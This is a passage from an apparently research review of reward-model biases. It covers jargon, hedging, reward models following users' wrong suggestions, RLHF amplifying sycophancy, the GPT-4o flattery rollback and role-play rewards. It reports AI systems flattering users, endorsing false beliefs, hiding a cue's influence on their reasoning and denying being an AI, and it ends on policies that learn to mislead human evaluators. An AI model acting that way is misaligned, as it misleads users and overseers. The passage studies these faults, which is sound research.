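The hedges in the earlier experiments weakened the claim, and the leading Skywork model penalized them heavily. A sentence added after the claim about what would change the writer's view leaves the claim as firm as before. It makes the writer look open-minded and may help a reader who wants to know which evidence matters. But a policy could add such a sentence to any opinion, however badly supported, and get the same reward. The test doesn't measure whether the stated confidence fitted the evidence, so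 it can't show that the model rewards calibration.

Opening with a claim that the answer is objective and free of political bias also raised the reward by a little over a point, but in this case the judge preferred the answers without it. The claim is no evidence of objectivity, since a biased answer could include it just as easily.

### Jargon, vagueness and what people choose

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people, rather than with a language model as the automated search did. They picked five features in advance: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. In one example of added jargon, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

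Bharadwaj and colleagues also addressed a weakness in the simpler method of comparing an original answer with an edited one. When GPT-4o adds jargon to an answer, it may also polish the prose, which gives the edited version two advantages over the original. They therefore had GPT-4o add the jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions so that any general polish affected both.

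The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and scored them with four reward models, all trained on the same set of Skywork comparisons. For four of the features, three online participants judged each pair and the majority decided. The researchers labelled the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about language processing research. They knew what they were testing, so the vagueness result is less independent.

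On average, the reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the jargon-heavy answer in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs and the answer formatted as a list in 89.5%. People liked lists about as much as the models did.

The reward models chose answers with jargon slightly less than half the time, so they didn't favor jargon in absolute terms. But their choices didn't reflect humans' strong dislike of it.

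Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how often a reward model's choice differed from the human majority's on the same pair. They call this "miscalibration", though it has nothing to do with whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Across the five features the rate was 39.4%, and for jargon and vagueness it exceeded 50%. A reward model that picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with people in

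$$0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 \approx 0.49$$

or 49% of pairs. So on jargon, the reward models did no better at predicting people's choices than a coin with the right bias.

The reward models' training data offer a partial explanation. In 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons, when only one response contained jargon, that response was chosen 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers tends to accompany other features, perhaps including real expertise, and a reward model can learn to favor the jargon itself. When people see two versions of an answer that differ mainly in jargon, they notice the jargon and mostly reject it.

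This doesn't fit well with the idea that reward models learn whatever persuades people, because jargon didn't persuade the participants, at least when they saw a plainer version beside it. No one checked whether the jargon-heavy or vague answers were less accurate, and a vague answer can be entirely true because it makes few claims that could be false. The study therefore shows that reward models' preferences about style differ from people's, but not that the models prefer false answers.

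### Repairing the bias with edited answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then used the same editing technique to make new training data. They took comparisons in which neither response contained jargon, added jargon to the rejected response, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen one. After training on 750 such pairs and 250 ordinary ones, its disagreement with people fell by about 17 percentage points for jargon and about 23 for vagueness. Its scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

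The repair worked less well for length and lists. The improvement for length was only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. For lists, where the reward models already matched people closely, their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

The jargon and vagueness results support the view that adding training pairs can correct a bias. They also suggest a way to label persuasive errors without relying on annotators to spot them. Whoever inserts a false detail into an answer knows which version contains it, so labeling the pair takes almost no extra work. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't try this with invented facts, and a reward model trained this way might learn to detect the rewriter's habits instead of the errors.

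### Who decides what counts as a bias

The automated search can find a bias only where the reward model and the judge disagree, so it misses any bias they share. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and found that they also favored vague answers more than people did. The models chose answers that agreed with the user roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer and may do better, but a search that relies on a language model as its judge could easily miss a bias toward vague answers.

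*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human preferences for this step, so the step doesn't depend on a language model's judgments. It keeps a candidate bias only if the reward model contradicts a clear human preference and the suspected feature also passes a counterfactual test in both directions. But if an invented quotation fools the human annotators too, they agree with the reward model and the method discards the case. Such errors matter most to the question of whether reward models prefer persuasion to accuracy, and finding them requires fact-checking or deliberately planted errors.

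The choice of prompts also limits how far the results extend. Skywork-V2-8B gave lists 2.30 extra points on requests for how-to guides and almost nothing on a broad mixture of prompts. It added 2.37 points for triple spaces on conspiracy theories and subtracted 3.68 for them on workplace emails. The figure of 2.52 for invented details may likewise apply only to questions about made-up events, and only to this reward model. Only seven of the 20 topics produced any feature that reached the final test. Medical advice, the closest topic to a patient consulting a GP, wasn't among them. The reward model may handle such questions well, or the search may have missed something.

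### Answers that hide what influenced them

An answer can also seem more credible because it leaves something out. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and kept the cases where the cue changed the model's answer. The models usually answered correctly without a cue, so most of these changes were to a wrong answer.

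For each question, the researchers sampled ten new responses and looked for two with the same final answer, one that admitted the cue's influence and one that didn't. One question asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The correct answer is the Mississippian, but both responses chose the Hohokam after a cue that a professor favored that answer. The candid response said Mississippian seemed the best fit but deferred to the professor, which gave the reader a reason to doubt its answer. The other gave no such reason, claiming that the Hohokam were known for temple mounds and never mentioning the professor.

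Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models that developers used in training, so they asked GPT-4o to rate each response from 0 to 10. Among pairs without a tied score, GPT-4o rated the response that hid the influence higher in 63% of those from a Gemini model and 71% of those from a Qwen model.

Some cues came with an instruction not to be biased by them, so a response that admits bias has broken the instruction. But the preference also appeared with cues without that instruction, including the professor's opinion.

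A bigger difficulty is that the responses in each pair are separate samples, so they can differ in length, clarity and much else besides the admission. A grader that always picked the shorter response would also have favored concealment, in 69 to 82% of pairs depending on the model. A response that argues for one option and then selects another is incoherent, and a grader might mark it down for that, whether or not it was candid. GPT-4o was told to reward responses that follow the user's instructions, with no mention of honesty or accuracy. A cleaner test would take a single response and add or delete only the sentence that admits the influence.

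Chua and Evans point out that a reward based only on the final answer would score both responses the same. It would remove the advantage of hiding the professor's influence, though only for questions with an answer key.

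## Answers that match the user's viewpoint

An answer can also score higher by agreeing with the user. This is a fault when the answer endorses a false belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds, but not when it respects the user's values. Researchers have tested reward models on both values and factual beliefs and found that they don't consistently favor answers that match the user's view.

### Simulated users with values and tastes

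*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether scorers can pick the answer that suits a described user. The users' values come from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire whose results researchers often summarize on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. The four ends of these axes are the benchmark's value dimensions.

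The researchers chose 18 survey respondents with different combinations of values and paired each with 16 sets of style preferences, creating 288 simulated users. Each user wants answers that are either long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold.

Each comparison starts with a question someone asked a chatbot, such as "Should I believe in God?" GPT-4o wrote two replies that lean toward opposite answers to a related survey item, without mentioning the survey. It then rewrote each reply in contrasting styles. A confident rewrite uses words like "certainly" and presents arguments as established facts, while a tentative one adds "perhaps" and "I think". Combining 288 users, 24 questions, four style contrasts and six ways of pairing the replies gives 165,888 comparisons.

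In the main test, the scorer receives the question, two replies and the user's full profile. The profile contains about 200 statements about values and four about style, so the scorer has to find the ones that matter for the question. In one published example, "God is not important in my life" appears among many statements about neighbors, immigration and trust in institutions, and the style section includes a preference for "humble, tentative responses".

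In four of the six pairings, the replies take different stances, and the correct choice matches the user's values, whatever its style. In the other two, both replies take the same stance, and the correct choice uses the user's preferred style. "Correct" therefore means suited to the user. Nobody checked whether the replies were true, and most of the questions have no factual answer.

### Finding the relevant facts

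Without a profile, the best-performing scorer chose correctly in 42% of comparisons, below the 50% expected from random choice. The full profile raised its accuracy to about 75%. The best scorers exceeded 99% accuracy when they received only the relevant facts about the user.

That last figure partly results from how the test items were selected, because Ghate and colleagues kept only questions and replies that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly from the relevant facts. It still shows that the replies differ enough to tell apart. The missing 25 points are lost because a long profile is difficult to use.

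The study's two trained reward models, both Skywork models with 8 billion parameters, did much worse than the best LLM judges. The one built on Llama reached at most about 59%, and the one built on Qwen reached about 63%. The 75% therefore came from one of the four judges, which were GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models. The judges gained more from the statements about values, while the trained models did better on style.

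Written reasoning raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values, and a small Qwen model's by 2 to 4. The other two judges didn't improve. For one secular user, GPT-4.1-Mini first picked a reply that affirmed faith. When it had to reason step by step, it cited the line about God and picked the reply that allowed for secular alternatives. The trained reward models return a score without written reasoning.

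### What scorers favor without a profile

Ghate and colleagues also recorded which replies the scorers chose when the scorers had no information about the user. Most favored long, formal and difficult replies, although Gemini preferred concise ones. The evidence on confidence is less clear. The researchers tie a preference for confident wording to GPT-4.1-Mini in particular in their results section, but they write in their discussion that five of the six scorers lean toward verbose and confident replies. The hedging experiments by Fein and colleagues are much better evidence that trained reward models prefer confident wording.

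All six scorers also leaned secular by default. For example, they favored replies that gave God little importance and expressed little national pride. A secular user may therefore get a matching answer even when her profile has no effect on the scores. The scorers were 1 to 2 points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones, a small difference in the direction this default would produce.

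### When style and viewpoint conflict

Suppose a secular user likes tentative answers. One reply leans secular but sounds certain, and the other leans religious but sounds tentative. The scorer receives both preferences but no indication of which matters more. The benchmark counts the secular reply as correct.

When the preferred style and the preferred viewpoint conflicted, all six scorers chose the style more often. The average gap was 32.8 percentage points, or roughly 66% against 34%. The Skywork model built on Qwen had the widest gap, at 46.6 points, or about 73% against 27%.

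The scorers must have been using the style lines in the profile, not just favoring long replies. Half of the simulated users want short replies, so a scorer that always picked the longer one would match the user's style only half the time. The scorers still favored style over values when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements of each kind, with at least one relevant value among them. The difficulty of using 200 value statements rather than four style statements therefore doesn't fully explain the result.

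In this comparison, reward models usually preferred a reply with the right style and the wrong position to one with the user's position in the wrong style. This counts against the claim that they favor faithful adoption of a viewpoint. A convincing performance of a viewpoint involves both style and position, and a reward model that favors the style may not favor the position.

Scorers may have favored the user's preferred style over the user's values because differences in style were easier to see. GPT-4o had instructions to create "maximum contrast" between styles but to weave the stance into an ordinary-sounding reply. The verbose replies averaged 218 words, against 49 for the concise ones. In the example about God, both replies call belief a personal decision, and on some topics the "misaligned" reply is merely more neutral than the aligned one. A fairer test would first choose style and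 value contrasts that scorers detect equally often when only one of them varies. Choosing the style also isn't clearly a mistake, since the user in these conflicts never said which preference mattered more.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Agreement is easier to judge when the question has a right answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that both people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes chose a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. "Sycophancy" has since become the usual term for this kind of agreement, though some researchers also use it for flattery.

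Fein and colleagues tested whether newer reward models still do this, using the same five reward models and four question sets as in their work on hedging. They added "I think the answer is", followed by one of the options, to the user's message, and kept the candidate answers equally plain. They counted only questions on which the reward model had scored the correct option highest before the suggestion was added.

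| Reward model | Followed the user's wrong suggestion | Kept the correct answer when the user suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork–Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork–Llama, 8 billion (the leader) | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork–Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute for AI, 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

A single sentence from the user made these models abandon a correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases. This is direct evidence that agreement with the user's stated belief can outweigh accuracy. The test involved no assigned role or persuasive writing, because each candidate only gave an answer.

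Stance mattered much more here than in the comparisons between values and style. One likely reason is that the viewpoint was much easier to match. The user named an option and the winning answer repeated it, whereas the simulated users' values were in a long profile and appeared only implicitly in the replies. Reward models may be giving credit for echoing what the user has just said, which is easier than representing a point of view.

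The right-hand column suggests that not every switch was deference. In about 11% of cases, the leading model dropped a correct answer that the user had just endorsed. Adding a sentence to the prompt apparently disturbs the ranking in other ways, which may also explain some of the switches to wrong answers.

Some deference may also be reasonable because a user's suggestion, like a hedge, is evidence about which answer is right. The reward models had ranked the correct option first on all these questions, but an option can come first by a narrow margin or by luck. If users suggest the right one of four options 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, a wrong suggestion should overturn the correct option's lead over the suggested one only if that lead is less than 7 to 1. Lucky guesses justify deference most for the OpenAssistant model, whose accuracy on these tasks was close to chance,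 and less for the others.

The rates also varied by subject. The leading model followed wrong suggestions on 11.7% of the general knowledge questions in PlausibleQA and 51.0% of the school mathematics questions. Four of the five models did worst on mathematics, perhaps because the candidate answers contained no working, so the models had little besides the user's suggestion to judge them by.

Ignoring users is also a flaw in a reward model, because their suggestions can be correct. The Allen Institute model was easier to mislead than the leading model, but it was also easier to correct. On questions it had got wrong, a correct suggestion moved it to the right answer 70 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 27 to 50% for the leading model.

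This explains why the repair that worked for hedges failed here. On the mixed reasoning questions in BigBench, removing the agreement direction from the leading model's activations cut harmful agreement from 30.5% to 17.7%, but also cut useful agreement from 35.9% to 16.0%. On school mathematics, the same repair raised the Allen Institute model's harmful agreement from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered its useful agreement from 96.3% to 27.6%. A good repair would have to depend on whether the user is right, which the reward model often can't detect.

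### How optimization can amplify agreement

A reward model's bias does most harm when a policy learns from it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training should make a policy agree more with false beliefs. They start from the standard description of the ideal result of RLHF. If $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the probability of each answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, the trained policy has probabilities

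$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes toward high reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward.

Now divide the answers to a prompt containing a false belief into those that agree with it and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share that agree before training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among the agreeing and the other answers. The share that agree after training is

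$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers endorse the belief that antibiotics cure colds, and each of those scores one point higher than every correction. The share of answers that agree rises to 54% with $\beta = 1$ and to 76% with $\beta = 2$.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n selection. In the same example, the selected answer agrees with the user whenever at least one sample does. The probability of this is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, with four samples and more than 99% with 16.

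When $\beta$ is small, only the average rewards matter, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. When $\beta$ is larger, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose half the answers agree with the user and half correct her. Every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 4. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.4, and with $\beta = 0.25$ the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, to 48%. With $\beta = 1$ it rises to 70%. A reward model could cause such a rise by giving a very high score to a rare answer that defends the user's mistake unusually well, and a test that compares only typical answers would miss the effect.

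Under this formula, a policy that almost never endorses false beliefs before training will still rarely do so afterward if the reward advantage for agreeing is small. With $\beta = 1$ and 1% of answers agreeing before training, a one-point advantage raises the share to only 2.7%, but a five-point advantage raises it to 60%.

These results make the rates that Fein and colleagues measured harder to interpret. The leading reward model followed a wrong suggestion on 31% of the questions it could answer, so it still ranked the correct answer first on most of them. Training a policy with this model should reduce agreement on prompts where corrections score higher and increase it where agreement scores higher. The overall change depends on the size of the score differences and how often the policy produces each kind of answer, neither of which these rates measure.

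Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to annotators who favor answers that affirm the user's stance, since optimization can enlarge such a bias but can't create it. In their experiments, answers that agreed with the user often received different rewards from answers that didn't, and the direction of the difference predicted how the policy's behavior would change. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training. The penalty must apply only to agreement with false beliefs, or it will also discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right.

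### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of release because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

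Shapira and colleagues cite public accounts of this kind as consistent with their argument. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores corrections half a point above agreement, and user ratings score agreement one point above corrections. Once the ratings carry more than half the weight of the main reward, the combined reward favors agreement. On OpenAI's account, the original reward signal was restraining the tendency that critics of RLHF expect reward models to encourage. But this is a company's explanation after the event, not a controlled experiment, and the update changed several things at once. Much of what users complained about was also praise and validation rather than agreement with a factual error, so the episode is better evidence about rewarding what pleases users than about how a reward model weighs a false belief against a correction.

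## Answers that stay in character

When a user suggests an answer, a reward model can give credit just for repeating it. Playing a role takes more than repetition, because the model being scored has to keep up a voice, a history and a set of beliefs over a whole conversation. Reward models often can't tell a good performance from a poor one, which they would have to do to favor role performance in general.

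### Choosing the better performance

Ding and colleagues built RoleRMBench from pairs of replies to the same role-play conversation. The prompt gives the character's profile. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the reply that human annotators preferred.

The conversations came from four existing collections, one of which draws on 771 books. The preferred replies are based on dialogue people wrote for novels, films and television. The competing replies came largely from a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which also reworded the human dialogue so that its style wouldn't reveal which replies people had written. After the rewording, the annotators' disagreement rate fell from 14.2% to 2.8%.

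Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in natural language processing, compared the replies on seven capabilities. Narrative covers opening a story, moving it forward and including the user's ideas. Scene transition means changing time or place smoothly, and role consistency means keeping the character's identity, tone and worldview. The other four are instruction following, safety, coherence over many turns, and attractiveness, which means holding the user's interest with expressive language.

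The annotators also considered five general qualities, including correctness and verbosity. They kept a pair only if the preferred reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. Of 1,000 candidates that Ding and colleagues tracked, 172 were kept, so the benchmark consists mostly of clear cases.

These are the percentages of pairs that four reward models got right. Among the general reward models, InternLM2 had the highest average and OffsetBias the lowest. The Skywork model is apparently the same one that did best in the hedging experiments.

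| Capability | Pairs (inferred) | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-V2–Llama, 8B | OffsetBias, 8B | RoleRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 54 | 70.4 | 53.7 | 44.4 | 90.7 |
| Scene transition | 66 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 90.9 |
| Role consistency | 71 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 39.4 | 80.3 |
| Instruction following | 50 | 76.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 | 94.0 |
| Safety | 59 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 91.5 |
| Multi-turn coherence | 63 | 68.3 | 63.5 | 49.2 | 82.5 |
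| Attractiveness | 68 | 75.0 | 64.7 | 45.6 | 88.2 |
| Average | 431 in all | 70.6 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 88.3 |

Ding and colleagues don't report how many pairs each category contains, but the percentages nearly determine the sizes. For example, InternLM2's narrative score of 70.37% fits 38 correct out of 54, and RoleRM's 90.74% fits 49 out of 54. Category sizes of 50 to 71 fit all but a few of the published scores.

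With so few pairs, a category score near 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 to 13 points. The average is steadier. If $p_i$ is the score in category $i$ and $n_i$ the number of pairs, its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{7}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{7} \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}}$$

which gives a margin of about 4 points for an average of 70% and 5 points for one of 50%. The order of the top three general reward models, which all scored between 70.1% and 70.6%, therefore means nothing. Four others averaged between 47.2% and 53.5%, and their results can't be distinguished from coin flips. RoleRM, which Ding and colleagues trained for role-play, leads by 17.7 points, far more than chance would explain. (Their figure of "over 24%" is the relative improvement.)

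LLM judges did no better than the best trained reward models. GPT-4o scored 69.1%, GPT-5 67.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65.2%, and the *RoleRMBench Leaderboard* lists GPT-5-mini at 69.3%. These figures may be slightly high because Ding and colleagues tried two judging methods and reported the better result.

### What the failures mean

The Skywork model heavily penalized a short hedge in the earlier experiments, yet it picked the better storytelling in only 54% of pairs here. Reacting strongly to confident wording evidently doesn't make a reward model good at recognizing role performance. We can't say that general reward models consistently favor the role performance that people prefer, because they often fail to identify it.

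A preference for accuracy doesn't explain why reward models chose replies the annotators had rejected, because the annotators apparently discarded any pair in which the preferred reply was less correct. Length may explain some of these errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose longer answers much more often than people did, and Ding and colleagues' annotators counted verbosity as a fault.

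The benchmark doesn't rule out that reward models favor crude signs of performance, such as catchphrases or theatrical stage directions. A reward model could favor those and still fail to detect when a character forgets her own past. Most of the pairs also seem to contain two attempts at the role, so the results don't show whether a reward model would prefer an attempt at the role to an ordinary answer.

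RoleRM's 88% also calls for some caution. Its training conversations don't overlap with the test, but some come from the same collections, and its annotators judged responses on the same seven capabilities. Part of its training data paired human-written dialogue with generated alternatives, much as the benchmark does. RoleRM may therefore have learned to detect traces of human authorship that survived the rewording and that a human reader wouldn't notice. It has certainly learned these annotators' preferences, but testing it on an independent set of role-play comparisons would show how well that learning carries over.

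### The annotation guide for RoleRM

For RoleRM's training data, annotators ranked five replies at a time in about 35,000 conversations. Each ranking yields ten pairs, or four if only adjacent replies are paired. Training on adjacent pairs alone didn't converge reliably because the replies were too similar, so Ding and colleagues used pairs further apart in the ranking. After filtering, they had about 205,000 human-labeled pairs.

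The annotation guide lists eight faults that can make a reply the worst of the five, including forgetting the persona, contradicting the earlier conversation, ignoring the user's intent, repeating old content and making errors of time, place or cause in the story. The best reply should show empathy, advance the plot, reveal personality and encourage the user to continue. If all five are mediocre, annotators choose whichever is most likely to keep the conversation going.

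No item penalizes a false claim about the world. The stubborn grandmother would lose credit for contradicting her profile but not for recommending penicillin, and this is the right way to score a fictional character.

But Ding and colleagues' training conversations also included "general assistant-style roles". Suppose the profile describes a GP and the user asks about antibiotics for a cold. The persuasive wrong answer about a five-day course doesn't contradict the profile, and its anecdote about the doctor's own practice might even count as personality. Annotators might find the plain correct answer emotionally flat or feel that it ends the conversation, and both are faults under the guide.

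Annotators might still penalize some false claims. Safety is one of the seven capabilities, so they might mark down dangerous medical advice, and some might treat an obvious falsehood as a "semantic error", which the guide penalizes heavily. RoleRM's training also included about 106,500 general-purpose comparisons. In 6,500 of them, the preferred answer was better on all five general qualities, including correctness. RoleRM may therefore have learned some preference for accurate answers, but Ding and colleagues don't report its performance on any test of factual accuracy.

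*ChARM* (2025) introduced another role-play reward model, along with 16,888 dialogues covering 1,108 characters, and used the model's scores to train policies. But specialization alone doesn't guarantee a good scorer, since CharacterRM, an earlier role-play reward model, averaged only 61.1% on RoleRMBench, below most of the general models.

### Three separate scores for a character

A written rubric makes it easier to see what a role-play reward omits. In *MOA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained role-playing policies on three scores that GPT-4o assigned with access to a reference answer.

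*Basic dialogue* is scored from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's instructions describe the ideal reply as "free of errors", but the scoring criteria cover only misunderstanding the question, giving an irrelevant reply and contradicting the established context.

*Persona knowledge* requires a reply to correctly answer any question the character could answer and to refuse any other. The reference answer determines which is required. A reply that refuses a question within the character's knowledge scores zero, but the criteria don't specify a score for answering such a question wrongly.

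*Style compliance* covers syntax, tone and vocabulary. Truth plays no part in it.

None of the three scores checks a response's claims against outside facts. A false claim can lose credit under the first two if GPT-4o detects a conflict with the reference answer, but not reliably if the reference contains the same mistake or doesn't cover the point. The persona knowledge criteria do penalize one kind of unfounded confidence, giving 2 out of 5 to a persona that confidently answers a question about an attribute missing from its profile. That rule discourages inventing details about the character, but no similar rule covers unfounded claims about medicine or history.

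The same criteria also penalize a reply for truthfully revealing that it comes from an AI model. Such a reply scores 1 or 2, and the top score requires that it "does not acknowledge being an AI". This is harmless when everyone knows that the conversation is fiction. But the criteria make no exception for a user who sincerely asks whether they are talking to a real person, so the reward favors staying in character over answering honestly.

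Liao and colleagues kept the scores separate because an average can hide a conflict between them. Replies with scores of (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) all have the same average, so ordinary training would reinforce them equally. Their method compares each score with its recent trend and gives the most weight to the one that has risen furthest above it. It also ignores replies that do badly on that score but have a high total. The method helps a policy learn several skills at once, but no choice of weights can make training reward accuracy if none of the scores measures it.

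Training on one score at a time improved that skill but not the other. On a test of answering what the character would know and refusing the rest, the policy scored 0.49 at the start, 0.71 after training on persona knowledge alone, and 0.46 after training on style alone. Style training raised the rating for the character's way of speaking from 4.18 to 4.48 out of 5. Liao and colleagues say knowledge training caused "a substantial degradation" in style, but that rating fell only 0.02 below the starting policy's. These results suggest that training one skill mostly neglects the other rather than actively working against it.

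One of their examples shows how role-play standards can work against technical content. The policy had to answer as a 17-year-old from New Zealand who excels at robotics and explain neural networks to classmates. Before training, it described how early layers detect lines and edges. Liao and colleagues considered this too technical for the character and preferred the trained policy's chattier version, in which artificial neurons "start talking to each other". Neither answer is clearly wrong, but the class could learn less from the preferred one.

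### Rewarding only the correct answer

By contrast, the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) ignores character. An answer earns 1 if its final result matches the key and 0 otherwise. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested the trained models on harder problems from MATH500 under each of 16 personas, including scientists, a carpenter and a kindergartener.

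Two LLM judges also rated the policies on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark with five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Two of the criteria are persona consistency, which measures whether the policy keeps its assigned identity, and linguistic habits, which measures whether it talks like the character.

| | Before training | RLVR | RLVR with varied personas | Fine-tuning on in-character solutions |
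|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 accuracy, average over personas | 42.5% | 46.8% | 47.1% | 37.4% |
| MATH500 accuracy, worst persona | 28.6% | 34.0% | 41.0% | 24.8% |
| Persona consistency | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.41 | 3.31 |
| Linguistic habits | 2.44 | 2.13 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| Average of all five persona ratings | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.87 | 2.77 |

Ordinary RLVR made the policy more accurate and less sensitive to the persona. The worst persona's accuracy rose from 62% of the best persona's to about 68%. Ratings for consistency and linguistic habits fell, which Oh and colleagues interpret as a loss of expressiveness. The average persona rating didn't fall, because other ratings rose, including the one for avoiding toxic replies.

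The persona ratings are also noisy. All are consistent with multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each is an average of 32 ratings, one from each judge for each of the 16 personas. If so, the drop in consistency totals only four rating points. If individual ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.25, so even the varied-persona version's 0.35-point lead over ordinary RLVR could be due to chance.

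In a second comparison, Oh and colleagues asked another LLM judge whether Llama-3.1-8B or the much larger Qwen3-32B, which had been trained with RLVR, sounded more like a kindergartener when solving mathematics problems. The judge chose Llama in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen in 33.0%, with the rest tied. But the models differ in much more than RLVR, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Their theory explains how a reward that never looks at voice can still change it. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a solution in a given voice is correct, and let $\beta$ measure how hard training pushes toward reward, as in the formula for agreement. (Their own $\beta$ is the reciprocal of this one.) Ideal training then gives

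$$\text{new share of a voice} \;\propto\; \text{old share} \times \big[1 + (e^{\beta} - 1)\,\mu\big]$$

Suppose a policy writes half its solutions in a kindergartener's voice, of which 30% are correct, and half in a textbook voice, of which 80% are correct. With $\beta = 2$, the multipliers are 2.9 and 6.1, and the kindergartener's share falls to 32%. If both voices were equally accurate, the shares wouldn't change. On this account, RLVR discourages a character only to the extent that playing it leads to mistakes. The formula assumes that voice and reasoning are separable, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

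Their remedy is to add a randomly chosen persona to each training prompt while still rewarding only the correct result, so the policy has to learn to solve problems in many voices. This version had the highest accuracy under its worst persona and the highest consistency rating in the table, even though it wasn't rewarded for staying in character. Fine-tuning on solutions that GPT-5-mini had rewritten in the persona's voice produced a similar consistency rating but cut average accuracy by about 5 points. Staying in character therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least in mathematics, where an answer key is available.

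Users don't always want a model's accuracy to stay the same across roles. In a separate test of released models, Llama-3.3-70B solved 72.6% of the MATH500 problems both as a carpenter and as a PhD graduate, but 67.5% when told to be "dumb". Oh and colleagues' stability measure counts that drop as a weakness. It is a weakness for someone who wants help with homework, but a novelist who asks for a dim character may want the mistakes, and a kindergartener who solves competition problems is out of character even if she talks like a child.

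### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests whether a reward model prefers an inaccurate answer that stays in character to an accurate one that drops the character. Nor do they pair a plain, correct answer from an expert persona with a wrong one that sounds more like the expert. Nobody seems to have published such a test, although one could easily have been missed. RoleRMBench excludes these conflicts, Liao and colleagues' scores were not independently fact-checked, and Oh and colleagues use their answer key to grade the policy, not to test what a reward model prefers. Ghate and colleagues set style against viewpoint, but most of their questions had no right answer.

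The evidence suggests that general and specialized reward models would score these answers differently. A general model may give an inaccurate GP little credit for staying in character, since it judges role performance poorly, but it may still reward the GP's confident tone and invented details. A specialized model such as RoleRM was trained to penalize breaks in character, so it seems more likely to prefer the inaccurate answer when the accurate one requires stepping out of the role. Its general-purpose training data might prevent this, but we can't tell how often without a direct test.

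## Whether training on reward makes models more convincing without making them more correct

If developers train a policy against a reward model that prefers persuasive errors, the policy may become more convincing while its answers stay just as inaccurate. To test this, researchers have to train a policy, check its answers against an answer key, and ask people which answers they believe. The best-known attempt is disputed, largely because of the information given to its policy and reward models.

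### Convincing people of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word). In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

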